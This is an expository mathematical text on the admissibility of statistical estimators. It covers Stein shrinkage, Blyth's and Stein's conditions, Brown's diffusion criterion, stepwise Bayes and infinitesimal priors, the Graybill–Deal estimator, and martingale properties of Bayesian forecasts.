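The average of ‖x‖² is ‖θ‖² + d, so x tends to be longer than θ. *A Geometrical Explanation of Stein Shrinkage* (Brown and Zhao, 2012) draws the problem in a plane. One axis is the direction of θ, and the other measures how far x is from that axis. The error has d − 1 coordinates perpendicular to θ, so a typical observation is ‖θ‖ along the first axis and √(d − 1) along the second. The point closest to θ on the line from the origin to this observation is (1 − (d − 1)/‖x‖²)x.

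This picture leaves out the error in the direction of θ, so it wrongly suggests that shrinking already helps in two dimensions. The factor 1 − c/‖x‖² shrinks x by a smaller proportion when that error makes x too long and by a larger one when it makes x too short. The rule therefore shrinks too little when shrinking would help most and too much when it does harm. Brown and Zhao account for this by averaging over two observations, one that is a unit too far along the first axis and one that is a unit short. The average gain is positive if c is between 0 and 2(d − 2), the same range as in the exact formula. One dimension is subtracted from d because the perpendicular error has only d − 1 dimensions, and a second because of the random error along θ.

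A statistician can shrink towards any point chosen in advance, not just the origin, and she gains most if θ is near that point. Stein pointed out that any admissible rule in three or more dimensions involves an arbitrary choice of this kind, because x, which is inadmissible here, is the best of the rules whose estimates shift by the same constant as the data.

Dominance here concerns total squared error, so the error for a single mean can still increase, and Stein worked out roughly how much. Suppose one of 100 means is 10 and the rest are zero. The best shrinkage factor is then about one half, so the estimate of the first mean is typically near 5, and its squared error is about 25, compared with 1 without shrinkage. The squared errors for the other 99 means add up to about 25 instead of 99. Someone who cares mainly about the first mean has no reason to prefer the James–Stein rule.

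Changing the loss can therefore change whether x is admissible. According to Johnstone, Brown studied rules that must do well for a range of weights on the squared errors of the coordinates. If the weights can be any nonnegative numbers, x is admissible in every dimension, but if the ratio of any two weights has a fixed bound, x is inadmissible in three or more dimensions. Brown also found losses that give larger means more weight and change the dimension at which x becomes inadmissible. With weights proportional to (1 + θᵢ²)^(1/3), divided by their sum, x is admissible in three dimensions and inadmissible in five or more. Brown later proved x inadmissible when the loss is the largest single error, although Stein had suspected that little or no improvement might be possible for that loss.

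The unbounded parameter space matters too. Johnstone reports a theorem of Brown and Hwang that if the parameter space is compact and further regularity conditions hold, combining admissible rules for separate problems always gives an admissible rule for the total loss.

### The James–Stein rule is also inadmissible

If ‖x‖² is less than d − 2, the factor 1 − (d − 2)/‖x‖² is negative, and the James–Stein estimate points away from x. The positive-part rule replaces negative factors with zero and dominates the James–Stein rule. To see this, fix the length of x and let −ax be the James–Stein estimate, with a > 0. Its squared error is

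a²‖x‖² + 2a x·θ + ‖θ‖².

Among observations of a given length, those that point towards θ are more likely than those that point away from it, so the average of x·θ is not negative. The average squared error is therefore greater than ‖θ‖², the squared error of estimating zero.

The positive-part rule is also inadmissible, because every admissible rule in this problem has the smooth form x + ∇ log m(x), and the positive-part rule has a kink where ‖x‖² = d − 2. This argument does not produce a better rule. Johnstone notes that the method used above for x, choosing a correction that lowers the expression inside the expectation at every x, cannot produce one either.

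Some admissible rules dominate x. Maruyama and Strawderman show that the generalised Bayes rule for the improper prior with density ‖θ‖²⁻ᵈ is admissible and that its risk never exceeds d, the risk of x. It cannot have the same risk function as x, because any rule that dominates x would then dominate it too. So it dominates x.

### Stein's necessary and sufficient condition

Blyth's theorem gives a sufficient condition. In 1955, a year before his paper on the normal mean was published, Stein gave a condition that is also necessary in many problems. Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021), in *Admissibility is Bayes Optimality with Infinitesimals*, state it as follows. For every state θ₀ and every ε > 0, there is a prior π with π({θ₀}) > 0 under which

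excess Bayes risk of δ* ≤ ε π({θ₀}).

Stein's condition allows the prior to depend on both θ₀ and ε, whereas Blyth's method uses one sequence of priors for all open sets. Stein's condition also does not require continuous risk functions, because it uses the prior mass of a single point.

A rule that meets the condition is admissible in any decision problem. Suppose another rule had risk lower by c > 0 at θ₀ and no higher elsewhere. Then the original rule's Bayes risk would exceed the minimum by at least cπ({θ₀}) under every prior π, which contradicts the condition when ε is less than c.

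For example, suppose a coin's probability of heads is either 0.3 or 0.7, and the forecast is 0.3. Under squared error, this forecast is admissible but is not Bayes for any full-support prior. If the prior puts mass v on the state 0.7, the forecast's expected loss exceeds the minimum by 0.16v². Dividing this excess by v gives 0.16v, which can be made arbitrarily small by choosing a small v. For the state 0.3, a prior that puts all its mass there makes the excess zero.

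For the converse, Stein made two assumptions. The first is that every sequence of rules has a subsequence with a limiting rule whose risk at each θ is no higher than the lower limit of the subsequence's risks there. The second is that the following game has a value for every θ₀ and γ > 0, meaning that it makes no difference who moves first. Nature picks π to maximise D(θ₀, δ) + γD(π, δ) and the statistician picks δ to minimise it, where D(θ, δ) = R(θ, δ) − R(θ, δ*) and D(π, δ) is the average of D(θ, δ) under π.

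If losses are bounded below, the proof is short. Suppose δ* is admissible but fails the condition for some θ₀ and ε.

1. Mix a point mass at θ₀ with γ times any prior π, and divide by 1 + γ. The resulting prior has mass at least 1/(1 + γ) on θ₀. Since the condition fails, the excess of δ* under it is more than ε/(1 + γ). Whatever π Nature picks, the statistician can therefore bring the payoff below −ε, so the value of the game is at most −ε.

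2. So for each γ there is a rule δᵧ with D(θ₀, δᵧ) + γD(θ, δᵧ) ≤ −ε/2 for every θ.

3. D(θ, δᵧ) cannot be below some fixed negative number for all θ, since δᵧ would then dominate δ*. Taking states where it is nonnegative or as close to zero as we like gives D(θ₀, δᵧ) ≤ −ε/2.

4. D(θ₀, δᵧ) also has a lower bound that does not depend on γ, because losses are bounded below. By the second step, D(θ, δᵧ) is then at most a constant divided by γ, for every θ.

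5. As γ grows, some subsequence of these rules has a limiting rule, whose risk is no higher than that of δ* at any θ and is lower by at least ε/2 at θ₀. It dominates δ*, which is a contradiction.

Duanmu and colleagues point out that, in problems regular enough for Stein's theorem, every admissible rule also has a proof by Blyth's method.

### Brown's diffusion

For a normal mean under squared error, Brown turned Stein's condition into a question about random motion. In Brown's version, according to Johnstone, a rule δ is admissible if and only if there is a sequence of finite measures with bounded support, each with mass at least 1 on the unit ball, along which the excess Bayes risk of δ tends to zero.

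An admissible rule must be generalised Bayes, so let δ(x) = x + ∇ log f(x), where f plays the part of m for the rule's own prior. For a finite measure with marginal g, put j = √(g/f). The excess of δ is then

4 ∫ ‖∇j‖² f dx.

For δ(x) = x, f is 1 and this is the formula used above. The question is again whether a function can fall from 1 on the unit ball to 0 far away while keeping this integral arbitrarily small.

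At each point between the unit sphere and the sphere of radius n, the function that minimises the integral equals the probability that a particle starting there reaches the unit sphere before the outer sphere. The particle moves by Brownian motion, a continuous random motion with no preferred direction, plus a drift of δ(x) − x when it is at x. As n grows, the probability of reaching the unit sphere first rises to the probability of ever reaching it. If that is 1 from every starting point, the motion is recurrent, and the minimum of the integral tends to zero. Otherwise the motion is transient, and the minimum stays above a positive number.

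Brown proved in 1971 that every admissible rule has a recurrent motion, and that recurrence is also sufficient for admissibility if δ(x) − x is bounded. He later used a prior on widely spaced points to show that recurrence may not be sufficient without the bound.

For the estimate x there is no drift, so the process is Brownian motion. In one or two dimensions, it is certain to return to the unit ball. In three dimensions, a particle at distance r > 1 from the origin reaches the ball with probability only 1/r, because it has too much space to wander off into. Blyth's method fails in three dimensions for the same reason, since the prior has to fade out over spheres whose area grows like r².

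If the prior has the same density in every direction, f depends only on r, and Brown's criterion reduces to an integral. Maruyama and Strawderman state the result in terms of r². In terms of r, the rule is inadmissible if

∫ r¹⁻ᵈ/f(r) dr, taken from 1 to infinity,

is finite. If the integral is infinite and the rule has bounded risk, the rule is admissible. In one dimension a similar test works without symmetry, and the rule is inadmissible if the integral of 1/f is finite in either direction. The inadmissible estimates x + 1 and x + 2x/(x² + 1) both fail this test, since f is proportional to eˣ for the first and to x² + 1 for the second.

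The drift also explains how much the James–Stein rule shrinks. On Brown's time scale, the distance r of a Brownian particle from the origin in d dimensions drifts outward at rate (d − 1)/r. The James–Stein correction adds an inward drift of (d − 2)/r, which leaves 1/r, the same as in two dimensions. The admissible rule for the prior ‖θ‖²⁻ᵈ makes nearly the same correction when x is large. The outward correction 2x/(x² + 1) is close to 2/x for large x, so it makes a one-dimensional particle escape as if it were in three dimensions.

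The prior ‖θ‖²⁻ᵈ is on the boundary of admissibility. A prior with density ‖θ‖⁻ᵃ far from the origin gives an inadmissible rule if a < d − 2, because it puts too much mass there. Maruyama and Strawderman multiply the boundary density by roughly the c-th power of log ‖θ‖. The resulting rule is admissible if c ≤ 1 and inadmissible if c > 1.

### Eaton's Markov chain

Brown's diffusion is specific to the normal problem. Eaton (1992), in *A Statistical Diptych*, found a similar criterion for general models using a Markov chain, a random process in which each step depends only on the present state. The chain moves from a state θ by drawing data x from the distribution with parameter θ, then drawing the next state from the posterior distribution given x under the improper prior.

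If this chain is recurrent, the posterior mean of every bounded function of θ is admissible under squared error, except that another estimator may do better on a set of θ values with prior measure zero. Eaton, Hobert and colleagues call such a prior strongly admissible (*Evaluation of Formal Posterior Distributions via Markov Chain Arguments*, 2008).

For a normal mean with the flat prior, drawing the data adds a standard normal error to each coordinate of θ, and drawing from the posterior adds another. The chain is therefore a random walk with N(0, 2I) steps. Like Brownian motion, it is recurrent in one and two dimensions and transient in three or more. The flat prior is thus strongly admissible in one and two dimensions.

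Recurrence is only a sufficient condition for admissibility, so a transient chain does not prove inadmissibility. Eaton and colleagues expected the flat prior to fail in three or more dimensions but knew of no rigorous proof. The James–Stein rule does not provide one, because it improves the estimate of θ itself, which is not a bounded function.

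## Exact characterisations of admissibility by richer kinds of prior

Blyth's method and Stein's condition use many ordinary priors to prove that one rule is admissible. Another approach is to broaden the definition of a prior so that a single prior of the new kind is enough.

### A second prior for data that the first rules out

In the problem with a two-tailed coin A and an ordinary coin B, a statistician who is certain of A can say anything after heads, because her prior gives heads probability zero. Suppose she also has a second prior, certainty that the coin is B, and uses it only for data that the first prior rules out. She then says A after tails and B after heads, and this rule is admissible.

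A stepwise Bayes rule extends this to a list of priors π₁, π₂, …, πₘ. For data that are possible under π₁, the rule minimises the posterior expected loss under π₁. For data that are possible under π₂ but not under π₁, it uses π₂, and so on until the list covers all the data. If the best action is unique for every x and the average risks are finite, the rule δ is admissible:

1. Suppose δ′ has risk no higher than δ at any θ. Its average risk under π₁ is then no higher either, so it must take the same unique best action as δ on all data possible under π₁.

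2. Those data contribute equally to the average risks of δ and δ′ under π₂. On the other data possible under π₂, δ again takes the unique best action, so δ′ must take it too.

3. Continuing down the list shows that δ′ and δ are the same rule, so no rule dominates δ.

Hsuan (1979), in *A Stepwise Bayesian Procedure*, found that this procedure produces every admissible estimator if there are finitely many states and the loss is strictly convex. Wald and Wolfowitz (1951), in *Characterization of the Minimal Complete Class of Decision Functions*, had already treated problems with finitely many distributions and decisions.

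If best actions can tie, the list has to rank whole rules. The statistician minimises average risk under π₁, then chooses among the tied rules by their average risk under π₂, and so on. With finitely many states, finite risks and mixtures allowed, a rule is admissible if and only if it comes out best for some list in which every state has positive mass under at least one prior. A rule that dominated the winner would tie with it until the list reached a state where the two differ, and would then beat it. Conversely, a supporting hyperplane at an admissible rule gives π₁. The rules that tie under π₁ lie in that hyperplane, which has one dimension fewer, and the admissible rule has a supporting hyperplane there too. (The new weights may be negative on states that the list already covers. Adding a large multiple of the earlier priors fixes this without changing the ranking of tied rules.)

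For example, if a coin's probability of heads is either 0.3 or 0.7 and there are no data, the forecast 0.3 under squared error is not Bayes for any full-support prior. But it is best for an ordered list of two priors, where the first puts all its probability on 0.3 and the second puts all its probability on 0.7.

### Estimating a coin's probability of heads

The plug-in rule estimates θ by S/n after S heads in n tosses. Under squared error, a stepwise argument proves it admissible. Start with a prior that divides its mass between a coin that never lands heads and one that always does. The only possible data are S = 0 and S = n, and the best estimates are 0 and 1, so any rule with risk no higher than that of S/n must agree with it there. The probability of every other outcome contains the factor θ(1 − θ). We can therefore divide the inequality between the two risks by θ(1 − θ) before averaging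 it over a uniform prior. The best estimate for S is then

∫ θ^S (1 − θ)^(n−S−1) dθ / ∫ θ^(S−1) (1 − θ)^(n−S−1) dθ = S/n.

This is the same as leaving out one head and one tail, then applying the Bayes estimate for a uniform prior to the remaining tosses. With S − 1 heads in n − 2 tosses, that estimate is ((S − 1) + 1)/((n − 2) + 2).

Johnson proved in 1971 that all admissible estimators have a similar form. Skibinsky and Rukhin (1989), in *Admissible Estimators of Binomial Probability and the Inverse Bayes Rule Map*, state his theorem with two whole numbers r < s between −1 and n + 1. An estimator is admissible if and only if, for some choice of r and s,

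- it is 0 when S ≤ r and 1 when S ≥ s;
- in between, it is the Bayes estimate from S − r − 1 heads in s − r − 2 tosses, for some prior that is not confined to the values 0 and 1.

Taking r = −1 and s = n + 1 gives the ordinary Bayes estimators, and r = 0 and s = n with a uniform prior gives the plug-in rule. Some of the other admissible estimators are strange. For example, with three tosses, it is admissible to estimate 1 if all three land heads and 0 otherwise.

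An estimator that increases with S may still be inadmissible. With one or two tosses, every nondecreasing list of estimates strictly between 0 and 1 is Bayes. With three tosses, Skibinsky and Rukhin show that such a list d₀ ≤ d₁ ≤ d₂ ≤ d₃ is admissible if and only if

(d₁ − d₀)(1 − d₁)(d₃ − d₂)d₂ ≥ d₀(d₂ − d₁)²(1 − d₃).

The reasonable-looking estimates 1/4, 1/3, 2/3 and 3/4 fail this test, since the left side is 0.0031 and the right side is 0.0069. Lowering the first and third estimates by 0.01 and raising the second and fourth by 0.01 reduces the risk by at least 0.00017 at every θ.

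Brown (1981), in *A Complete Class Theorem for Statistical Problems with Finite Sample Spaces*, extended the stepwise description to most estimation problems in which the data can take only finitely many values. Each step of his algorithm requires the Bayes rules for a modified problem, much as the plug-in rule required dividing by θ(1 − θ). The resulting rules form a complete class. If the loss is strictly convex, this class is minimal, so it contains exactly the admissible rules. *Complete Class Theorems for Estimation of Multivariate Poisson Means and Related Problems* develops a stepwise form with improper priors for counts, which have no upper limit.

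Survey statisticians have used the method to avoid writing down a prior for a whole population. Meeden (2011), in *Discussion of "Impact of Frequentist and Bayesian Methods on Survey Sampling Practice"*, recommends choosing a posterior after seeing the sample and checking that the posteriors for different samples fit together stepwise. His main example is the Polya posterior, for cases where the unsampled units should resemble the sampled ones. It simulates the rest of the population by repeatedly drawing a value from an urn of sampled values and putting it back with a copy. The expected population mean is then the sample mean. No single prior gives all of these posteriors, but a list of priors does. The first prior covers populations where every unit has the same value, the next covers populations with two different values, and so on.

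When the data can take infinitely many values, the Bayes rule at each step may be unique only up to sets of probability zero. Roussanov (1999), in *Stepwise Bayes distributional inference for a finite population*, finds that stepwise Bayes rules are in general only "almost" admissible and need further conditions to be fully admissible.

### Finitely additive priors

If the states are 1, 2, 3, …, no ordinary prior can spread its mass evenly over them. Ordinary probability is countably additive: the probabilities of a sequence of disjoint events add up to the probability of their union. If every state had zero mass, the total would therefore be zero. A finitely additive prior must satisfy this rule only for finitely many events at a time, so it can give each state zero mass and the whole set mass 1. The average of a risk function that has a limit as θ grows can then be that limit.

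Heath and Sudderth used finitely additive priors in 1978 to characterise extended admissibility. Duanmu and Roy report the theorem as showing that every rule that is Bayes under such a prior is extended admissible, and that the converse holds if the loss is bounded and the class of rules is convex. Duanmu and Roy replace the bounded loss with the weaker condition that each rule has a bounded risk function.

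The converse follows from the hyperplane argument for compact problems, with a different set N. Let r* be the rule's risk function, and let N contain every bounded function that is below r* by at least some positive amount that is the same for every θ. This set is open whether or not Θ is compact, and if the original rule is extended admissible, N contains no risk function. A hyperplane between N and the risk functions gives a linear map that is nonnegative for nonnegative functions. On the bounded functions, every such map is, after rescaling, an average under a finitely additive prior, so the proof needs neither compactness nor continuity.

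These priors are harder to use than ordinary ones because minimising the posterior expected loss for each x may no longer minimise the average risk, and so may not give a Bayes rule.

The theorem also does not distinguish admissible rules from those that are only extended admissible. For a normal mean θ in any dimension, the estimator x is Bayes among estimators with bounded risk under some finitely additive prior that gives every bounded set zero mass. In three or more dimensions the James–Stein rule dominates x, but its advantage tends to zero as ‖θ‖ grows, so its average advantage under such a prior is zero.

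### Priors with infinitesimal mass

An infinitesimal is a positive number smaller than every positive real number. No real number is infinitesimal, but nonstandard analysis, a branch of mathematical logic, adds infinitesimals and their infinite reciprocals to the real numbers.

For any finite number of the conditions x > 0, x < 1, x < 1/2, x < 1/3 and so on, some real number satisfies them all, but no real number satisfies the whole list. The enlarged system contains a number that does. The general principle, called saturation, is that if any finitely many conditions from a suitable list have a common solution, then so does the whole list. A second principle, transfer, is that statements of first-order logic that are true of the real numbers are also true of the enlarged system, so the statistician can calculate with infinitesimals much as she would with real numbers.

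Duanmu and Roy prove that a rule is extended admissible within a convex class of rules if and only if, under some prior in the enlarged system, its average risk exceeds that of every rule in the class by at most an infinitesimal. They assume nonnegative losses and finite risks, but place no conditions on the parameter space or the distributions of the data.

One such prior for the estimate x of a normal mean is N(0, K²I) with K infinite. By transfer, the excess Bayes risk of x is still d/(K² + 1), which is infinitesimal in every dimension d. In one dimension, the prior mass of a bounded interval is of order 1/K and the excess risk is infinitely smaller than this, so Blyth's method works with this one prior instead of a sequence of priors.

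Duanmu and Roy also apply infinitesimal priors to a problem with infinitely many unknown quantities, estimating a whole distribution function from n observations. The loss is the squared error integrated over a finite measure. The empirical distribution function estimates the probability of a value at or below t by the fraction of observations at or below t. Cohen and Kuo proved by induction in 1985 that this estimator is admissible, and saw technical obstacles to a proof with an ordinary Dirichlet process (a standard prior over distributions). Duanmu and Roy avoid these obstacles by spreading the Dirichlet process's mass over a hyperfinite set (an infinite set that shares the first-order properties of finite sets) that contains every real number.

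### Exactly the admissible rules

Duanmu and Roy left open whether a similar theorem holds for admissibility itself, and Duanmu and colleagues proved one. Suppose the loss is bounded below, every available rule has finite risk, and the class of available rules is convex. Then a rule is admissible if and only if it is Bayes among the available rules under a prior that gives every state positive, possibly infinitesimal, mass.

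The comparison is only with ordinary rules, those that exist before the number system is enlarged. Take the forecast 0.3 again, and give the state 0.7 an infinitesimal mass v. The average risk of another forecast p exceeds that of 0.3 by

(p − 0.3)(p − 0.3 − 0.8v).

For any real p other than 0.3, the two factors have the same sign, because 0.8v is smaller than the distance from p to 0.3. So 0.3 beats every other real-valued forecast, even though both states have positive mass. The forecast 0.3 + 0.4v would do slightly better, but it is not a real number.

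One direction of the theorem has the same proof as for finitely many states. The proof still works because, if a rival dominates the rule, then by transfer the rival's risk is also no higher than the rule's at the additional states of the enlarged system.

The other direction starts with an admissible rule δ* and finitely many rivals.

1. Suppose no mixture of the rivals has the same risk function as δ*. Each mixture then has higher risk than δ* at some state, and so do all mixtures with nearly the same proportions. Since the possible proportions form a compact set, there are finitely many states such that every mixture is worse than δ* at one of them. (If a mixture does have the same risk function as δ*, one applies the argument to the directions leading away from that mixture.)

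2. Restrict the problem to these states and any finite number of others. The rule δ* is still admissible among mixtures of itself and the rivals, and the risk set has finitely many corners. As in the proof by linear programming, there is a prior with positive mass on each of these states under which δ* does at least as well as every rival.

3. Now list all the conditions on the prior. For each available rule, δ* must have an average risk at least as low, and each state must have positive mass. By the second step, an ordinary prior can satisfy any finite number of these conditions. By saturation, one prior in the enlarged system satisfies them all.

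The mass on a given state may have to shrink as the list of rivals grows, which is why it can end up infinitesimal.

### A complete version of Blyth's method

From this theorem, Duanmu and colleagues derive a version of Blyth's method that can in principle prove every admissible rule admissible. It uses one prior from the enlarged system and a positive number ρ, which may be infinitesimal. A rule is admissible if its excess average risk over the available rules, divided by ρ, is infinitesimal or zero, and the prior's mass on each state is at least a positive real multiple of ρ. If risk functions are continuous, open sets can replace single states in the mass condition. For an admissible rule, the excess is zero under the theorem's prior, and ρ can be the smallest mass in that prior's hyperfinite support.

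They state this result without requiring the class of rules to be convex, but the proof relies on convexity, and the result can fail without it. For example, if the only other rules are the two constant guesses, contradicting the toss is admissible but fails the condition, because its excess average risk is at least 0.2 under every prior.

The theorem does not help to find the prior, because the saturation argument assumes that the rule is admissible and proves that a suitable prior exists without constructing it. For a normal mean in two dimensions, the prior N(0, K²I) does not work, and one still has to find a prior that falls off logarithmically.

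Duanmu and colleagues also give a version with finitely additive priors. It assumes that every rule has a bounded risk function and that the set of rules is compact in some topology in which the risk at each θ is continuous in the rule. Under these assumptions, a rule is admissible if and only if it satisfies Stein's condition with finitely additive priors in place of ordinary ones. Their introduction omits the compactness assumption and describes the result as an equivalence, for bounded risk functions, between admissibility and being Bayes under such a prior. That cannot be right, because "always say A" in the problem with the two-tailed coin has bounded risk and is Bayes but inadmissible.

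Here too the class of rules must be convex. But under these assumptions the minimax theorem applies to the game in Stein's proof, and ordinary priors with finite support already satisfy his condition, so there is no need for priors that are only finitely additive.

### The Graybill–Deal estimator

Duanmu and colleagues test their method on a problem from 1959. Two laboratories measure the same quantity μ, each taking n normally distributed measurements, with unknown variances σ₁² and σ₂². If the variances were known, the best unbiased estimate would weight each laboratory's mean by the reciprocal of its variance. The Graybill–Deal estimator puts the sample variances S₁² and S₂² in their place, which gives

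X̄₁ + (X̄₂ − X̄₁) S₁²/(S₁² + S₂²),

where X̄₁ and X̄₂ are the two sample means. Duanmu and colleagues describe its admissibility among all estimators as an open question. In 1982 Sinha and Mouqadem asked a narrower one, whether it is admissible among estimators of the form X̄₁ + (X̄₂ − X̄₁)φ, where the weight φ lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the sample variances.

All these estimators are unbiased, and their risk under squared error is

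σ₁²σ₂²/(n(σ₁² + σ₂²)) + ((σ₁² + σ₂²)/n) E[(φ − w)²], where w = σ₁²/(σ₁² + σ₂²).

The first term is the same for every φ, so the problem is to estimate the ideal weight w from the sample variances. Duanmu and colleagues give each variance an independent inverse gamma prior, with density proportional to t^(−α−1) e^(−β/t), where α is a real number between 0 and 1/2 and β is infinitesimal. The Bayes weight is

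(S₁² + 2β/(n − 1)) / (S₁² + S₂² + 4β/(n − 1)),

which differs from the Graybill–Deal weight only through β. They calculate that the excess Bayes risk is at most a real multiple of β, while the open sets they need have mass of at least a real multiple of β^(2α). The ratio is of order β^(1−2α), which is infinitesimal, and they conclude that the estimator is admissible in this class.

The proof has two gaps. When n = 2, the posterior means of the variances are infinite, so the calculation needs n ≥ 3. For every n, the theorem's assumption of finite average risks also fails, because α is below 1/2 and the prior gives so much weight to large variances that every estimator in the class has infinite average risk. The proof bounds the excess by averaging over the variances for fixed data and then over the data, but when the averages are infinite, the order of averaging can change the result.

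The same calculation would prove a false result in a simpler problem. Let s be a sum of squares such that s/σ² has a chi-squared distribution with ν ≥ 2 degrees of freedom, and let the loss from estimating σ² by a be (a − σ²)²/σ². The estimator s/(ν + 2) dominates every other multiple of s. With α = 1/4, the calculation gives an excess of order β for s/(ν + 1/2) and a mass of order β^(1/4) for bounded open sets, which would make this estimator admissible too. A sound proof for the Graybill–Deal estimator would need a prior with finite average risks, perhaps one with a cutoff at large variances, and a new bound on the excess.

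## Martingale conditions and why they do not characterise admissibility

The theorems so far identify admissible rules by means of priors. A Bayesian's forecasts also form a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value, given the past, equals its present value. One can check this property without knowing her prior, but the check can't replace the search for a prior, because some martingales are inadmissible and some sequences of admissible forecasts are not martingales. Under conditions given below, every admissible sequence is a martingale if we judge admissibility by the forecaster's total loss over all her forecasts.

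### Posterior means form a martingale

A forecaster announces a probability of heads before each toss of a coin whose true probability of heads, θ, is unknown. The n-th toss is Xₙ, which equals 1 for heads and 0 for tails. If she has a prior π for θ, her Bayes forecast after observing n tosses is the posterior mean mₙ = E[θ | X₁, …, Xₙ], under both squared error and log loss.

The prior predictive law draws θ from π once and then tosses a coin with that probability of heads. Under this law

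E[mₙ₊₁ | X₁, …, Xₙ] = E[ E[θ | X₁, …, Xₙ₊₁] | X₁, …, Xₙ ] = E[θ | X₁, …, Xₙ] = mₙ.

The middle step holds by the tower property, because averaging a conditional expectation over the extra toss gives the conditional expectation without it. The same proof works for the posterior mean of any bounded function of θ.

With a uniform prior, for example, the forecast after one head is 2/3. Another head raises it to 3/4, and a tail lowers it to 1/2. The forecaster gives these outcomes probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, so the expected next forecast is 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3.

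### Three probability laws

Whether a sequence is a martingale depends on the probability law that generates the data. Polson and Zantedeschi distinguish three:

- the prior predictive law, which draws θ from the prior;
- the forecaster's own law, under which the next toss lands heads with whatever probability she has just announced;
- the true law, under which θ is fixed.

For Bayes forecasts under a single prior, the first two laws are the same, because the prior predictive probability of heads given the past is mₙ. Such forecasts are therefore self-consistent, meaning they form a martingale under the forecaster's own law.

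A Bayesian forecaster's forecasts form a martingale under her own predictive law, but usually not under the true law. Suppose she forecasts heads with probability m, and her forecast will move to u after heads and d after tails. By her own forecast, the expected next forecast is mu + (1 − m)d = m. If the true probability of heads is θ, the expected next forecast is θu + (1 − θ)d, which equals m only if the forecast is already correct (θ = m) or the next toss will not change it (u = d). Otherwise, her forecasts tend to drift towards θ as she learns. For example, if θ is 0.9 and the first toss lands heads, a forecaster who started with a uniform prior now forecasts 0.667, and her expected next forecast under the true law is 0.725.

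For each θ, risk is the average loss under the true law. A martingale condition under a different law restricts how each forecast relates to the next, but it does not limit how far the forecasts can be from θ.

### A self-consistent rule with infinite risk

The plug-in rule forecasts S/n after S heads in n tosses. If the next toss lands heads with probability S/n, the expected next forecast is

(S + S/n)/(n + 1) = S/n,

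so the rule is self-consistent. Polson and Zantedeschi use it to show that self-consistency is not sufficient for admissibility. For every θ strictly between 0 and 1, the first n tosses are all tails with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ. The rule then forecasts 0, and the next toss lands heads with probability θ, which makes the log loss infinite. The plug-in rule therefore has infinite risk at every such θ. The Bayes rule for the Jeffreys prior, whose density is proportional to 1/√(θ(1 − θ)), forecasts (S + 1/2)/(n + 1). Its risk is finite everywhere, so it dominates the plug-in rule.

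The problem does not show up under the plug-in forecaster's own law. After the first toss, she gives heads probability 0 or 1, so under her own law every later toss repeats the first and she has no further loss. This is the prior predictive law of someone whose prior allows only coins that always or never land heads.

Polson and Zantedeschi also simulated both rules 10,000 times with θ = 0.3. To keep the plug-in rule's results finite, they changed its forecasts of 0 and 1 to 0.000001 and 0.999999.

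| Tosses seen | Jeffreys rule, average log loss | Clipped plug-in rule, average log loss | Probability that all tosses agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.694 | 1.286 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.658 | 0.757 | 0.028 |
| 25 | 0.630 | 0.633 | 0.00013 |
| 50 | 0.621 | 0.621 | 0.00000002 |

The figures for the plug-in rule depend heavily on the clipping threshold. With five tosses, clipping at 10⁻¹² instead of 10⁻⁶ would raise its average loss to about 2.0. Clipping also breaks self-consistency. After five tails the clipped forecast is 10⁻⁶, but the expected next forecast under the forecaster's own probabilities is about 1.17 × 10⁻⁶, because a head would raise the forecast to 1/6.

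Even always forecasting 1/2, regardless of the data, dominates the plug-in rule here. This constant forecast has a risk of log 2, or 0.693, at every θ. With five tosses and θ = 0.3, it does about as well as the Jeffreys rule.

The result also depends on excluding θ = 0 and θ = 1. If they are included, the plug-in rule has zero risk at both. Any rule that matches it there must also forecast 0 after n tails and 1 after n heads, so its risk is infinite at every θ in between. The plug-in rule is then admissible under log loss, as is every other rule that makes those two forecasts.

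### Self-consistent rules with finite risk

The failure can also occur without infinite losses. Suppose the forecaster starts at 1/2 and after each toss moves her forecast halfway towards the outcome, 1 for heads or 0 for tails. If her current forecast is p and the next toss lands heads with probability p, her expected next forecast is p + (p − p)/2 = p. Her forecasts are therefore self-consistent, and they never reach 0 or 1.

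After a head and then a tail she forecasts 0.375, but after a tail and then a head she forecasts 0.625. These two orders are equally likely whatever θ is, so the order carries no information about θ. Replacing both forecasts with their average, 0.5, lowers her risk under squared error by θ(1 − θ)/32. It also lowers her risk under log loss, which is strictly convex too, so the original forecasts are inadmissible under both losses.

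The mean of a normal sample gives an example in which the order does not matter. Let the observations come from a d-dimensional normal distribution with unknown mean θ and identity covariance, and let x̄ₙ be the average of the first n. If the next observation comes from a normal distribution centred on x̄ₙ, then the expected value of

x̄ₙ₊₁ = (n x̄ₙ + Xₙ₊₁)/(n + 1)

is x̄ₙ. The sample mean is therefore self-consistent in every dimension, with a finite risk of d/n under squared error. It is admissible in one and two dimensions, but in three or more the James–Stein rule dominates it. The martingale calculation treats each coordinate separately and is the same for every d, so it cannot detect the change at d = 3.

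### The same forecasts under squared error

Under squared error the plug-in rule for the coin is admissible. A stepwise Bayes argument proved this above, and an ordinary prior also works if one first changes the loss to

(θ − a)²/(θ(1 − θ)).

For θ strictly between 0 and 1, this multiplies every rule's risk at θ by the same positive number, so it does not change which rules dominate which. Under a uniform prior, the best estimate is S/n when S is between 1 and n − 1, by the same calculation as in the stepwise argument. If S = 0, the integrand behaves like a²/θ near θ = 0, so the integral is infinite unless a = 0. Similarly, a must be 1 if S = n.

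The plug-in rule is therefore the only Bayes rule for this loss and prior. Its risk under the new loss is 1/n at every θ, so its Bayes risk is finite, and uniqueness makes it admissible.

The same sequence of forecasts is thus admissible under squared error but inadmissible under log loss, with θ strictly between 0 and 1 in both cases. Self-consistency involves only the forecasts, so it cannot characterise admissibility, and neither can any other condition that leaves out the loss.

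### Admissible forecasts that do not form a martingale

Admissibility at each sample size does not require forecasts at different sample sizes to come from the same prior. Suppose a forecaster uses the uniform prior after one toss and the Jeffreys prior after two. Each rule is the only Bayes rule for its prior, so each is admissible under squared error and log loss.

After one head she forecasts 2/3. If the second toss also lands heads, she will forecast (2 + 1/2)/3 = 5/6, and if it lands tails, (1 + 1/2)/3 = 1/2. Her expected next forecast under her own law is

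2/3 × 5/6 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 13/18,

which is above the current forecast of 12/18.

Both priors give heads a probability of 1/2 on the first toss. As Polson and Zantedeschi remark, when the prior changes with the sample size, it is not enough for successive priors to give consistent probabilities to the data. The priors would also need to agree on the joint distribution of θ and the data, which would make them the same prior.

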